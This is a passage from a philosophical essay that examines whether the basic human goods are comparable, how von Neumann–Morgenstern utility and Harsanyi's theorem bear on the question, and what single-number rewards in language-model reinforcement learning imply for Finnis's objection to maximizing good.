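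Stephen Kershnar gives a blunter example in the Buffalo exchange. A town can build either a playground, where hundreds of children will play for thousands of hours, or a library, where one person will borrow one book and read only the first page. It is hard to believe that neither project is better. His colleague David Hershenov replied that something intrinsically good would be lost without the library. That is true, but the playground could still be better.

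Koons suggests that such comparisons succeed because a nearly perfect instance of one good contains, in a sense, the value of marginal instances of similar goods, so that excellence in painting includes the value of mediocre singing. This is hard to understand, since a great painter may be unable to sing at all. His verdicts about three imagined people are more convincing. The first does only what he excels at, the second excels at much but also dabbles, and the third deliberately avoids everything he could do well. Koons is unsure how the first two lives compare but thinks both are clearly better than the third.

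Tollefsen accepts some comparisons of this sort. He says that Bach's *Goldberg Variations* are a greater work than Charli xcx's pop album *Brat*, and that some people lead better lives than others, all things considered. But he regards these as judgments from the outside, and says that someone deciding what to listen to faces two options, each with its own appeal. This distinction has some force for a tired man choosing an album, but much less for a town council or a parent choosing on behalf of other people, because how well those people's lives will go is a large part of what they are deciding.

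### The golfer and the drowning child

Unlimited incomparability seems to have absurd consequences when a life is at stake. The legal scholar R. George Wright argued that anyone who accepts it can have no conclusive moral reason, under ordinary circumstances, to interrupt a coffee break to save a friend from a painful accidental death. In a private communication, he also asked about choosing between saving a small child without risk and playing golf for another hour. George (1992) set out to answer Wright in *Does the "Incommensurability Thesis" Imperil Common Sense Moral Judgements?*

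George applies the thesis only to basic values, not to instrumental ones such as money. In the version of the case that Shea quotes, the golfer notices a child drowning in a water hazard. George counts skilful play as a basic value, so he cannot say that the golf is worthless in itself. He thinks the golfer must save the child, but he denies that the reason is the greater value of the child's life. In his view, a rule telling people to choose the weightier basic value would be incoherent. George derives the golfer's duty from the Golden Rule, which defeats the golfer's reason to go on playing.

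Shea accepts that this answers Wright, because it shows that the choice need not be arbitrary, but he thinks it gives the wrong explanation. In his view, the Golden Rule requires the golfer to stop because we would want other people to give up something less important to save something more important of ours. He tests this by changing the example so that the child is swimming happily and asks the golfer to join in and make it more fun. The Golden Rule no longer requires the golfer to stop playing. The rule is the same in both cases, and the obvious difference is how much the child stands to lose.

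George could appeal to Finnis's view that people applying the rule must consult their feelings. But a decent person feels much more strongly about a drowning child than about a bored one, and Shea explains this better by saying that a child's life matters more than an hour of golf.

Grisez, Boyle and Finnis offer a more general reply, which Shea also discusses. They say that morality and the conditions of human life set "natural priorities" among a good person's interests, without making any basic good more valuable than another. For example, they argue that children should put obedience to their parents' legitimate commands before any other interest, since nobody survives childhood without a family. They also give religion a special place because they think it is at stake whenever someone chooses between right and wrong.

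Shea objects that these priorities cover only a few of the comparisons people make, and that they concern what is morally required, whereas his examples concern what is good for a person. Both objections seem right. He also argues that a natural law theorist should explain moral priorities by the value of the goods, because the theory is supposed to derive morality from goods. This argument is less persuasive, because Finnis treats fairness between persons as a requirement of practical reasonableness and has never claimed to derive it from amounts of value.

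Dependence between goods explains some verdicts well, including the one about the dinner and the hospital. But many comparisons involve neither dependence nor a moral norm. Suppose a six-year-old has one free afternoon before her family moves abroad. She can spend it with her closest friend, who will have other company otherwise, or she can count the blades of grass on a lawn. She has no duty to visit and no plan of life for the visit to fit into, and the friendship does not make the counting possible. Most parents would still think the afternoon with her friend was better, and that she would miss something by counting, even if she felt like doing it.

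Jim Delaney, another participant in the Buffalo exchange, asked Tollefsen about a nearly identical comparison, between knowing a trivial fact and spending meaningful time with a close friend. Tollefsen replied that people should generally prefer richer realizations of the good to shallower ones, though a promise or the need to rest can change what is reasonable. His examples, Bach against Charli xcx and Shakespeare against the thriller writer Lee Child, each compare instances of the same kind of good. If his advice also applies to choices between friendship and knowledge, he has accepted that some instances of different goods are comparable. If it does not, he needs to explain why richness counts within one kind of good but not between different kinds.

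Some people may resist ranking a life above a game because they feel that any comparison demeans the life. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, addresses a similar feeling about friendship and money in reply to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. She observes that incomparability is symmetrical, so if friendship and a dollar are incomparable, neither is better. People who call friendship "incomparably" better than money mean that it is vastly better, which is a comparison. A person could also hold that no amount of money is ever as good as a friendship, which would express great respect for friendship while still ranking the two. Likewise, calling life and golf incomparable does not give the drowning child's life priority over the game.

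### Goods as voters

Koons considers another argument for incomparability, which he constructs from a theorem about voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's rankings into one overall ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Koons replaces each person's ranking with a ranking of the options by how much they offer of one good. The ranking for knowledge, for example, places one option above another if it offers more knowledge.

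A simple case shows how trouble arises. Three goods rank three jobs as follows.

| Good | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Archivist | Teacher | Gardener |
| Friendship | Teacher | Gardener | Archivist |
| Health | Gardener | Archivist | Teacher |

If the majority decides, archivist beats teacher by two votes to one, teacher beats gardener and gardener beats archivist, so there is no best job. Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty from majority voting to every other rule that meets his conditions. Applied to a finite number of goods and at least three options, they are:

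- The rule must give a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of votes.
- If every good favours one option over another, so must the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options must depend only on how each good ranks those two.
- No single good may always get its way.

Koons states the last condition too weakly, requiring only that more than one good make a difference in some case. A strict order of priority, with knowledge always first and health used only to break ties, would meet that requirement and the other conditions while still giving a complete ranking. Arrow's own condition excludes such an order, but someone who believes in a strict hierarchy of goods, as a few Thomists might, can reject that condition and always give the highest good priority.

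As Koons explains, people who believe in comparability can also reject other assumptions. Some combinations of goods are impossible, such as knowledge without life, so a rule need not cover every combination. There might also be infinitely many goods, in which case the theorem does not apply. His best reply concerns the third condition, under which the rule can depend on which job offers more knowledge but not on how much more. Someone who would accept slightly worse health for much more knowledge is relying on the information that this condition excludes. To use the theorem against such a person, Finnis would first have to show that the sizes of these differences are irrelevant.

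Even if every condition holds, Arrow's theorem shows only that no acceptable rule ranks every option. The theorem is consistent with a rule that ranks most options and leaves the three jobs unranked, and with the judgment that a child's life matters more than a round of golf. Koons therefore concludes that it supports limited incomparability at most.

### How much incomparability the objection needs

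Chang and Koons appear to disagree about what a maximizer needs, but they can both be right. Chang says that maximization requires comparability but not precise units. Koons says that consequentialism requires a complete cardinal scale, because nearly every choice involves risk. A ranking with one option, or several equally good ones, at the top is enough for someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to. But someone in Ana's position, who has to weigh a chance of something better against a chance of something worse, also needs to know how much better and how much worse.

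The objection to maximizing *expected* good requires only the second of the three claims, that the goods have no cardinal scale, which Shea, Koons and the new natural law theorists all accept. It does not require any goods to be incomparable. An agent could know that life matters more than golf and friendship more than counting grass, and still have no numbers to multiply by the probabilities.

For choices without risk, the objection needs incomparability only among options that are not worse than any other. Suppose a city council can build a hospice, a concert hall or a car park, and the first two are incomparable but both better than the car park. The council has reason to reject the car park, but there is no best option for a maximizer to choose. If the council could also afford a plan better than all three, the incomparability of the hospice and the concert hall would no longer matter.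 The objection therefore depends on how often incomparable options remain after people reject the worse ones. Neither Koons nor Shea estimates this, and examples such as the golfer suggest that it happens less often than Finnis supposes.

The new natural law theorists have a separate reason for making a stronger claim. Tollefsen believes that consequentialism inevitably follows if goods are commensurable, and that consequentialists must deny that killing innocent people is always wrong. He therefore rests the prohibition on the claim that no benefit of killing can outweigh the life destroyed. Philip Reed, another of his critics, worries about making such an important rule depend on such a disputed thesis, and Hershenov suggests that one could forbid killing one person to save two because each has infinite value. The objection to maximization does not need Tollefsen's stronger claim, but it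 does need to rule out getting the missing numbers from somewhere other than the goods, such as the agent's own choices between gambles.

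## The reply that utility only represents choices

To decide whether to take an unreliable train to her friend's house, Ana needed to know how good an evening of reading is compared with a visit and a breakdown. Decision theorists can find her a number without measuring friendship or knowledge. They ask her which gambles she would accept, and if her answers are consistent, they can describe her as maximizing expected utility. This "utility" is a numerical record of her preferences, not an amount of pleasure, satisfaction or anything else in her evenings. If AI researchers mean only this by maximizing utility, then nobody needs to do the sum across different goods that Finnis criticized.

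### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem behind this reply in 1944. It concerns preferences between gambles. *VNM Theorem*, an entry on the online rationality and AI forum LessWrong, defines a gamble as either an outcome or a set of gambles with probabilities attached.

In the table below, X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ~ Y means the agent is indifferent between them. The expression *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y stands for a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise.

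| Axiom | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent has a preference between any two gambles or is indifferent between them. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | The agent's ranking never runs in a circle. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse gamble is exactly as attractive as one ranked between them. | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then Y ~ *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z for some *p* from 0 to 1 |
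| Independence | Mixing the same third gamble into two others in equal proportions leaves their order unchanged. | X ≽ Y exactly when *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≽ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any *p* above 0 |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of *u* under X is at least as high as under Y.

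More than one set of numbers will do. Anyone can replace *u* with

*v* = *a* × *u* + *b*, where *a* is greater than 0,

and the new numbers will describe the same preferences in the same way. This is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

### Where Ana's number comes from

Call the evening with the friend A, the evening of reading B and the evening on the broken-down train C. Ana prefers A to B and B to C. She thinks about setting out with various chances of arriving and finds that she is indifferent between setting out and staying at home when the chance is 70 percent. Since the choice of scale is free, let *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. Then

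*u*(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

If she multiplied each score by 100 and added 20, the scores for the three evenings would be 120, 90 and 20. The gamble would then be worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90, again the same as reading. On both scales, reading is 70 percent of the way from the train to the friend.

The number is useful because it applies to choices Ana has not yet considered. Suppose she is already out and must choose between two lines. One gives her an 80 percent chance of getting home to read, and the other a 50 percent chance of reaching her friend. Otherwise, the line she chose breaks down. The expected utilities are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so if she obeys the axioms, she takes the line home. She never has to ask how many units of knowledge a friendship is worth, and the calculation would work the same way even if friendship and knowledge had nothing in common.

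But reading's utility of 0.7 does not explain why Ana is indifferent at 70 percent, because she got that number from her indifference. It would be like explaining why a runner came third by pointing to the 3 beside her name in the results. The real explanation might be that Ana saw her friend last week, that she has reached the last chapter of a novel, or that she hates taking risks with her evenings.

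### Two meanings of one word

This reply uses "utility" in a sense that is easy to confuse with a much older one, because economists use both. In *Utility*, Broome (1991) starts with the word's ordinary English meaning, usefulness. Bentham narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, and the economist W. S. Jevons adopted his definition in the 1870s. According to Broome, economists later began using the word for the good itself rather than the tendency to produce it, so a person's utility came to mean how well off that person is. Modern economic theory then added the technical meaning, the value of a function that represents someone's preferences.

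Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, suggests that this ambiguity may have led some economists to the theory that one thing is better for a person than another if and only if the person prefers it. He thinks the theory is obviously false. He used to brush his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he believed it was good for them, until his dentist hinted that he was wearing them out. A utility function that represented his preferences would have given thorough brushing a higher number than quick brushing, even if quick brushing would have been better for him.

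The confusion is more harmful when there is risk. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome objects to the assumption that the numbers from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem measure *how much* good a person gets. He calls this Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli. If it were true, risk to a person's good could never be bad in itself. For someone whose days are good in proportion to the hours they spend thinking about philosophy, one hour for certain would be as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds it quite plausible that the certain hour is better.

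Ana's case shows how much the assumption matters. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could square all of a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers and still describe that person as maximizing the expected value of the square root of the new numbers.

| Evening | Utility | Utility squared |
|---|---|---|
| With the friend | 1 | 1 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| On the train | 0 | 0 |

If the middle column measures how good the evenings are for Ana, reading is well over halfway from the train to the friend, and she is neutral about risk. If the right-hand column measures it, reading is slightly less than halfway, and she is cautious. Her choices are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which column is correct. Arrow concluded that the middle column is only an especially convenient way to state the laws of her behaviour, and that it has "nothing to do with welfare considerations".

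### Harsanyi and his critics

The economist John Harsanyi took the opposite view, and he built a defence of utilitarianism on it. His aggregation theorem starts with a fixed group of people and a ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person, together with a ranking by how good they are overall. He assumed that all these rankings obey the axioms. He also assumed that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and that it is better overall if it is also better for somebody. It follows that, on suitably chosen scales, the overall ranking is given by a simple sum:

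overall value = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

where *u*₁ is the first person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and so on.

Earlier utilitarians had mostly taken the adding for granted. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call Harsanyi's work a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. Broome thinks the theorem makes a remarkable link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality, but that saying it supports utilitarianism is perhaps an overstatement.

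The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem is about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Suppose each of the three evenings is exactly as good for Ana's neighbour Ben as it is for her. The right-hand column shows how good each evening actually is. Ben is neutral about risk, so his utility for reading is 0.49, while Ana's is 0.7 because she is cautious. If a planner can get only one of them off the train to go home and read, adding utilities favours Ana, although both would gain the same amount of good. Arrow had made a similar complaint, that people's tastes for gambling would govern the distribution of income.

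Harsanyi never accepted the objection. He accused Sen of proposing to act as a utilitarian while choosing words that disguised this. In 1975 he argued that a von Neumann–Morgenstern function must indicate how important various goals are to a person because, "as its name shows", it is a utility function. Broome thinks Harsanyi misunderstood the word "utility" here, but that his work contains the materials for a much better argument.

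Greaves offers a more sophisticated defense of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" may not have referred to any one definite quantity. She imagines people moving cubic packages of different sizes through doorways. They agree about which packages are bigger, but the question whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide has no definite answer, because the phrase could refer to side length, face area or volume. If the meaning of "well-being" was similarly unsettled, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise, and in her view his mistake was at most failing to say that he was doing so. She accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem does not show that everyone's well-being has the same weight in the sum.

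Greaves makes Harsanyi's use of the word defensible, but he would have to concede a point that Finnis would welcome. If she is right, eliciting preferences between gambles did not reveal how much better one life is than another. Economists adopted a scale where there had been none, which Finnis has always said people can do. Greaves also grants, for the sake of argument, that possible lives have a settled ranking from better to worse, as cubes do by size. Packages of different shapes match Finnis's view of the basic goods more closely. A long thin box may be bigger than a squat one by its longest side but smaller by its volume, so even the order depends on the measure.

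### Representing a choice and grounding it

Koons makes a related distinction from within the natural law debate. He distinguishes the claim that a set of numbers represents a person's choices, meaning that it fits everything the person chooses, from the claim that the numbers ground those choices. On the second claim, the choices are rational *because* they maximize the expected value of those numbers.

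Decision theorists since Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage have defended the claim about representation with Dutch book arguments. According to Koons, these show that people whose choices don't fit any utility function can accept combinations of bets that defeat their own purposes. For example, someone might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents whatever the weather. But Koons sees little or no reason to accept the claim about grounding. He thinks it amounts to claiming to have discovered a hidden essence of rationality, which is speculative at best.

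Koons also points out that the betting arguments give people, at most, a practical reason to adopt some permissible way of weighing options, without singling out one as correct. New natural law theorists already allow people to adopt private scales, so he concludes that these arguments have no force against them. Ana could therefore maximize expected utility perfectly, with a utility of 0.7 for reading, and Finnis would have no reason to call her confused. He also would not have to say that a friend who gave reading 0.3 had made a mistake.

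Koons doubts that private scales can do everything the new natural law theorists want. Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen write that a choice sets a priority that stands until the person changes it by another choice. Koons replies that a priority the person may legitimately cancel settles nothing, and that consistency with one's past becomes one more good to compare with the rest. This is too harsh on Finnis, who makes keeping one's commitments a requirement of practical reasonableness, so a scholar who gives up scholarship on a whim acts unreasonably. But the utility theorem contains no such requirement. If Ana's number for reading falls from 0.7 to 0.3 next week, her preferences may satisfy the axioms in both weeks, and the theorem gives no reason to think they have improved or worsened.

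### Gaps in the ranking

The theorem also assumes that preferences are complete, which believers in incomparability deny. Suppose Ana would set out if her chance of arriving were above 80 percent and would stay at home if it were below 40 percent. In between, she doesn't think that either option is better or that they are equally good, so her preferences are incomplete. No single percentage makes her indifferent, and any utility for reading between 0.4 and 0.8 fits her preferences.

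A decision theorist might answer that Ana will do *something* when the chance is 60 percent, and that her choice will reveal her preference. Broome says that economics books often define preference in this way, so that preferring A to B means that one would choose A if one had to choose between them. He jokes that this will do for donkeys but not for people. The donkey in the old story starves because it cannot decide between two equally delicious bales of hay, whereas a person who is indifferent simply takes one without preferring it. The same seems true of a person who takes one of two options she cannot compare.

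Defenders of the reply therefore face a dilemma. If a preference is whatever Ana would pick, completeness is easy to satisfy, but her utilities will reflect arbitrary picks as well as considered ones. If a preference is a judgment that one option is better, completeness is a strong claim about value, which Finnis rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers also deny that rationality requires complete preferences, although most decision theorists think it should at least be possible to fill the gaps consistently.

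### Twitching robots and tea drinkers

A further difficulty comes from the freedom to decide what counts as an outcome. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour whatsoever maximizes some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let *h* be a complete history of the robot and its surroundings, and define

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is what the robot would do at that point, and 0 otherwise.

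The robot is certain to score 1, and no other behaviour could score more, so it is a perfect maximizer of *U*.

The same trick can make people who seem plainly irrational count as utility maximizers. Imagine a man who prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee and tea to cocoa, and who will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps he can have the tea he started with and be three pennies poorer. His preferences between drinks break the transitivity axiom. But if the outcomes are whole histories, one can give the highest utility to the history in which he makes exactly those three swaps, and by that measure he has done as well as possible. A description that fits the robot, the tea drinker and a wise judge equally well cannot be used to guide or criticize any of them.

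The theorem has more content if someone fixes the list of outcomes first. If the only outcomes are Ana's three evenings, she would break the axioms by preferring a 50 percent chance of an evening with her friend to an 80 percent chance of reading. She could reply that there are four outcomes, because getting stuck on the cautious route home is worse than getting stuck on the way to a friend. To rule this out, one has to say which differences between outcomes matter, and the axioms do not settle that.

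Shah argued against the idea that theorems of this kind show that advanced AI will be *goal-directed*, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees and says that these arguments do imply some pressure towards such behaviour. If she is right, advanced systems may come to resemble Ana more than the robot. But this is a prediction about how they will behave, and gives no reason to think the outcomes they favour will be good.

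### Advice to maximize good

Consequentialists want to give advice, and a representation of preferences doesn't help them do that. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, defines utilitarianism as the view that one should do whatever will bring about the greatest amount of good. If "good" meant only the numbers that represent Ana's preferences, the advice would be useless to her, because those numbers are constructed to be highest for whatever she most prefers. Advice is useful to her only if it gives her a reason to prefer one option to another before she has made up her mind.

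Consequentialists can use the theorem in a better way. Broome observes that the formal theory consists only of axioms and what follows from them, so one can replace "the person prefers" with "is better than" throughout. He thinks that betterness satisfies the axioms fairly well, though not perfectly. If a ranking of gambles by goodness satisfied all four axioms, the theorem would supply numbers for it. "Choose the option with the highest expected number" would then be a definite instruction, whether the numbers measured amounts of good or, as Arrow thought, were only a convenient summary.

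So Finnis is mistaken to think that maximizing good makes sense only with a dominant end or a common factor, since a complete ranking of gambles by betterness would be enough. To defend his conclusion, he has to deny that there is such a ranking, or that it satisfies the other axioms. Koons's stronger claim, that without a cardinal scale every choice involving risk also involves incomparability, cannot be quite right. A 90 percent chance of seeing the friend is plainly better than a 60 percent chance if the alternative in both cases is the same breakdown. But denying that there is a cardinal scale does imply that some gambles would remain hard to rank even after more careful thought.

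The theorem converts a complete ranking of gambles into numbers, so a consequentialist who does not yet know whether a risky trip to see a friend is better than a quiet evening with a book still has to find the ranking. Finnis's criticism therefore succeeds against anyone who treats utility as an amount of overall good that is present in each outcome and explains why one is preferable to another, but not against people who use utility only to record preferences. Finnis's own scholar, with a settled plan of life, could have preferences consistent enough for an economist to summarize in a single function. A reward in AI training differs from Ana's 0.7 because engineers assign it before the system has any settled preferences to record.

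## What a single reward number does in training

Developers decide how to score a language model's answers, and the scores help to determine what it will prefer, if it comes to prefer anything. The theorem used to give Ana's evening of reading a utility of 0.7 applies to preferences that already exist and can be seen in choices between gambles. It is therefore a weaker defense against Finnis's objection here, and a version of the objection that fails against economists may still succeed against the people who train AI systems.

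### How one number changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In one common version for language models, each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. A scoring program gives each answer one number. The program may be a reward model, which developers fit to people's comparisons of earlier answers, or a simple check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.
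3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's internal settings so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the below-average ones become less likely.

Imagine that someone sends the model a first novel and asks for help getting it ready for literary agents. Answer A polishes the opening chapter and drafts a covering letter, but barely mentions that the plot falls apart halfway through. Answer B explains what is wrong with the plot and offers little else. The scoring program gives A 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for candour, and gives B 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for candour. With equal weights, the totals are

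A = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

B = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

The average of the two rewards is 0.675, and B's is higher, so training reinforces B. If the developers give helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and candour 0.3, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.62, so training reinforces A. The result flips when the weight on helpfulness passes five ninths, or about 0.56. Moving that weight from 0.5 to 0.6, which a developer might consider a small adjustment, would therefore reverse what the model learns from this pair.

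An answer with 0.9 on both scores would beat A and B under any weights, so Finnis's objection doesn't apply as long as training can still find such answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a version of this method in 2024 that also divides each answer's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

signal = (score − group average) / standard deviation

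In a group of two, the signals are then always +1 and −1. B's lead of 0.05 under equal weights counts as much as A's lead of 0.13 under unequal ones, so training uses only the order of the two answers. In larger groups the relative sizes of the gaps also matter, but multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the signals, just as doing so to von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent.

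### How developers combine scores

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, describe the weighted sum as the prevailing method. They object that a high score on one dimension can hide a serious failure on another. They also point out that a weighted sum can never select some options, even though no alternative beats them on every score.

Suppose the model writes a third answer, C, that does a moderate job of both tasks and scores 0.65 for both helpfulness and candour. C totals 0.65 whatever the weights are, while the better of A and B always totals about 0.68 or more. C therefore never has the highest total, although many writers would find it the most useful of the three. Other ways of combining the scores give other results.

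| How the scores combine | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for candour | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.65 | A |
| Multiply the two scores | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.42 | B |
| Take the lower of the two scores | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | C |

AI companies have published several such formulas. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes adding a reward for correct answers to a reward for sticking to one language, because the model tended to mix languages as it reasoned. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. NVIDIA researchers proposed GDPO in January 2026 because comparing only total scores can erase differences between answers that did well in different ways. GDPO compares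 the answers on each score separately, then adds up the results. Other models may use other formulas, but all three of these produce a single number for each answer.

### The objection in premises

No new natural law theorist appears to have published Finnis's argument as an argument about AI. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas comes closest in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), which criticizes AI scientists for treating optimization as the core of rationality. Much like Finnis, he lists achievement, understanding, friendship and play among the elements of well-being. He thinks teaching may be a better career for him than surgery even though no single career is the best. He says such cases cast doubt on whether there is an "optimizing function" that picks out the single best option. But he calls his view humanistic ethics, and he does not discuss how a reward changes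 a model.

*Alignment to What?*, a natural law essay on AI by a Thomist (a follower of Aquinas), denies that weighing is the right way to judge a proposal to sacrifice an innocent person. This resembles Finnis's view, but the essay's main argument is different. It holds that human preferences are too unstable to guide AI and that developers should look instead to facts about human nature, much as we judge a drawing of a triangle by what a triangle is. Finnis does not derive the basic goods from facts about human nature, and the essay does not use his argument about measurement.

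The objection therefore has to combine claims from separate literatures:

1. Finnis holds that the basic human goods have no common measure, so reason alone cannot supply exchange rates between them.
2. Finnis concludes that an instruction to bring about the greatest overall good has no definite meaning.
3. AI researchers report that reinforcement learning gives each answer one number and makes high-scoring answers more likely.
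4. AI researchers also point out that one number per answer puts every pair of answers in order, or ties them, even if each answer offers more of a different good.
5. Together, these claims imply that the number cannot be a measurement of overall good. Its ranking of such pairs depends on exchange rates that someone adopted or that the scoring method happened to produce.
6. So a developer who says that training makes a system pursue the greatest overall good is not making sense, and the system may favour some goods over others for reasons that have nothing to do with how good they are.

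The second premise holds only if there is no complete ranking of gambles by goodness, since such a ranking would supply the exchange rates. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez accepts that goods form a hierarchy in several senses. He holds, for example, that bodily satisfactions matter only as part of some fuller good, but he denies that any of these hierarchies provides a common denominator.

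The example of the novel is also simplified. Helpfulness and candour are not on Finnis's list of basic goods, and a helpful answer might serve someone's health, scholarship or friendships. A score of 0.9 for helpfulness may therefore already reflect a trade-off between basic goods before anyone chooses a weight for candour.

### Whether the weights are a commitment

Developers could give the economists' reply, that the reward records their own preferences about what the model should do. This may be roughly true of a team that has thought about manuscripts, prefers B and sets the weights so that B wins. But the team will not have a view about every pair of answers the model could write, and the scoring program will rank them all anyway, so the reward will not show any gaps in the team's preferences.

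If the reply is about the model's own preferences, it gets the order of events wrong. Ana was already indifferent between two evenings, and her number came from that. When training starts, the reward does not describe anything the model prefers. If the finished model reliably prefers candid answers, the reward helped produce that preference, so the developers can't defend the number by saying it merely records one.

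Finnis's own work gives developers a better defence, because they can present the weights as a standard they have adopted, like a speed limit. DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language is a good example. The company found that the reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. DeepSeek could make that choice without a measurement showing it was the correct trade-off between accuracy and readability, which no measurement could have shown.

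Finnis would still ask how the developers made the commitment and on whose behalf. His scholar gives up other things in her own life, and a community that raises its speed limit takes the extra risk on its own roads. A developer's weights can affect millions of people who had no part in choosing them. (The papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* makes this different complaint, about who chooses the values, in a passage quoted by Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*.)

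Sometimes nobody chooses the exchange rate. A reward model fitted to thousands of people's comparisons will behave as if a certain amount of helpfulness could make up for a loss of candour, although none of those people may have decided on the amount. It is hard to call this a commitment. Like a speed limit set at the average speed of a town's drivers, the rate might turn out to be sensible, but nobody has deliberated about it.

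So the fifth step of the objection seems correct, but it allows for developers who know they chose their weights and can defend that choice. The charge of confusion in the sixth step applies only to developers who think they have measured the good.

Even a modest developer might worry that the method favours one side. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel discusses what he calls the simple thesis, that researchers can solve the technical problem of alignment first and add whatever values they like later. He thinks it will probably be easier to align AI with moral theories that also maximize something over time than with alternatives such as *satisficing*, which requires only that people have enough of certain goods.

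This bias is not absolute. A developer could give a reward of 1 to any answer that scores at least 0.6 on both measures and 0 to everything else, in which case only C would pass. With a threshold of 0.4, all three answers would get 1, and training on them would not push the model toward any one of them. Reinforcement learning can therefore avoid favoring one acceptable answer over another, which is close to what Finnis recommends. But it can do so only by scoring them as equal, and Finnis denies that options with different kinds of appeal are equal.

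### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that every goal or purpose can be well understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward over time. If this *reward hypothesis* is true, Finnis's scholar has a reward function too, and training a machine on one leaves out nothing that matters to having goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) want their field to reconsider the hypothesis, although they credit it with inspiring many of the field's best-known results.

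They rely on *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), in which Michael Bowling, Abel and others worked out when the hypothesis holds. The paper defines a goal as a set of preferences about outcomes, and says a reward captures the goal if ranking agents by expected total reward gives the same order as those preferences. It proves that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth condition about time, called temporal indifference.

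In its simplest form, the fifth condition implies that adding the same first step to two futures shrinks the difference in value between them to a fixed fraction, γ, of its original size. Suppose γ is 0.9 for a day's delay and Ana values an evening with a friend 10 units more than an evening of reading. The difference must then be 9 units if both evenings are a day away, and 8.1 units if both are two days away.

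The theorem also concerns rewards that are *Markov*, meaning each one depends only on the current situation and the next step, not on how the agent got there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such rewards cannot express preferences about how events unfold over time. For example, visiting a friend today may matter more because Ana promised yesterday that she would. A programmer can get around this by including the promise in the description of today's situation, but would have to think of every commitment that might matter.

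Abel and colleagues conclude from the completeness axiom that a reward function can express a goal only if the values involved are all comparable and commensurable. They mention happiness and justice as values that may be incomparable, and ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They add that the independence axiom rules out some reasonable attitudes to risk.

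Their conclusion is correct if goods are incomparable, but too strong if they are only incommensurable. A reward, like a utility function, could capture the goals of someone who has settled preferences about beaches and breakfasts but thinks no common unit measures both.

Comparing answers within a group limits the problem further. Training compares each answer only with other answers to the same request, so a score of 0.7 for advice about a novel need not be worth the same as 0.7 for advice about a rash. This helps less as tasks get longer. If a developer trains an agent to manage a family's affairs for a month and gives each month one score, that score has to cover the children's schooling, the grandmother's care and the holiday.

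Abel and colleagues ask researchers to notice what they give up by using rewards and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they do not propose abandoning rewards.

### Apples, oranges and Isaiah Berlin

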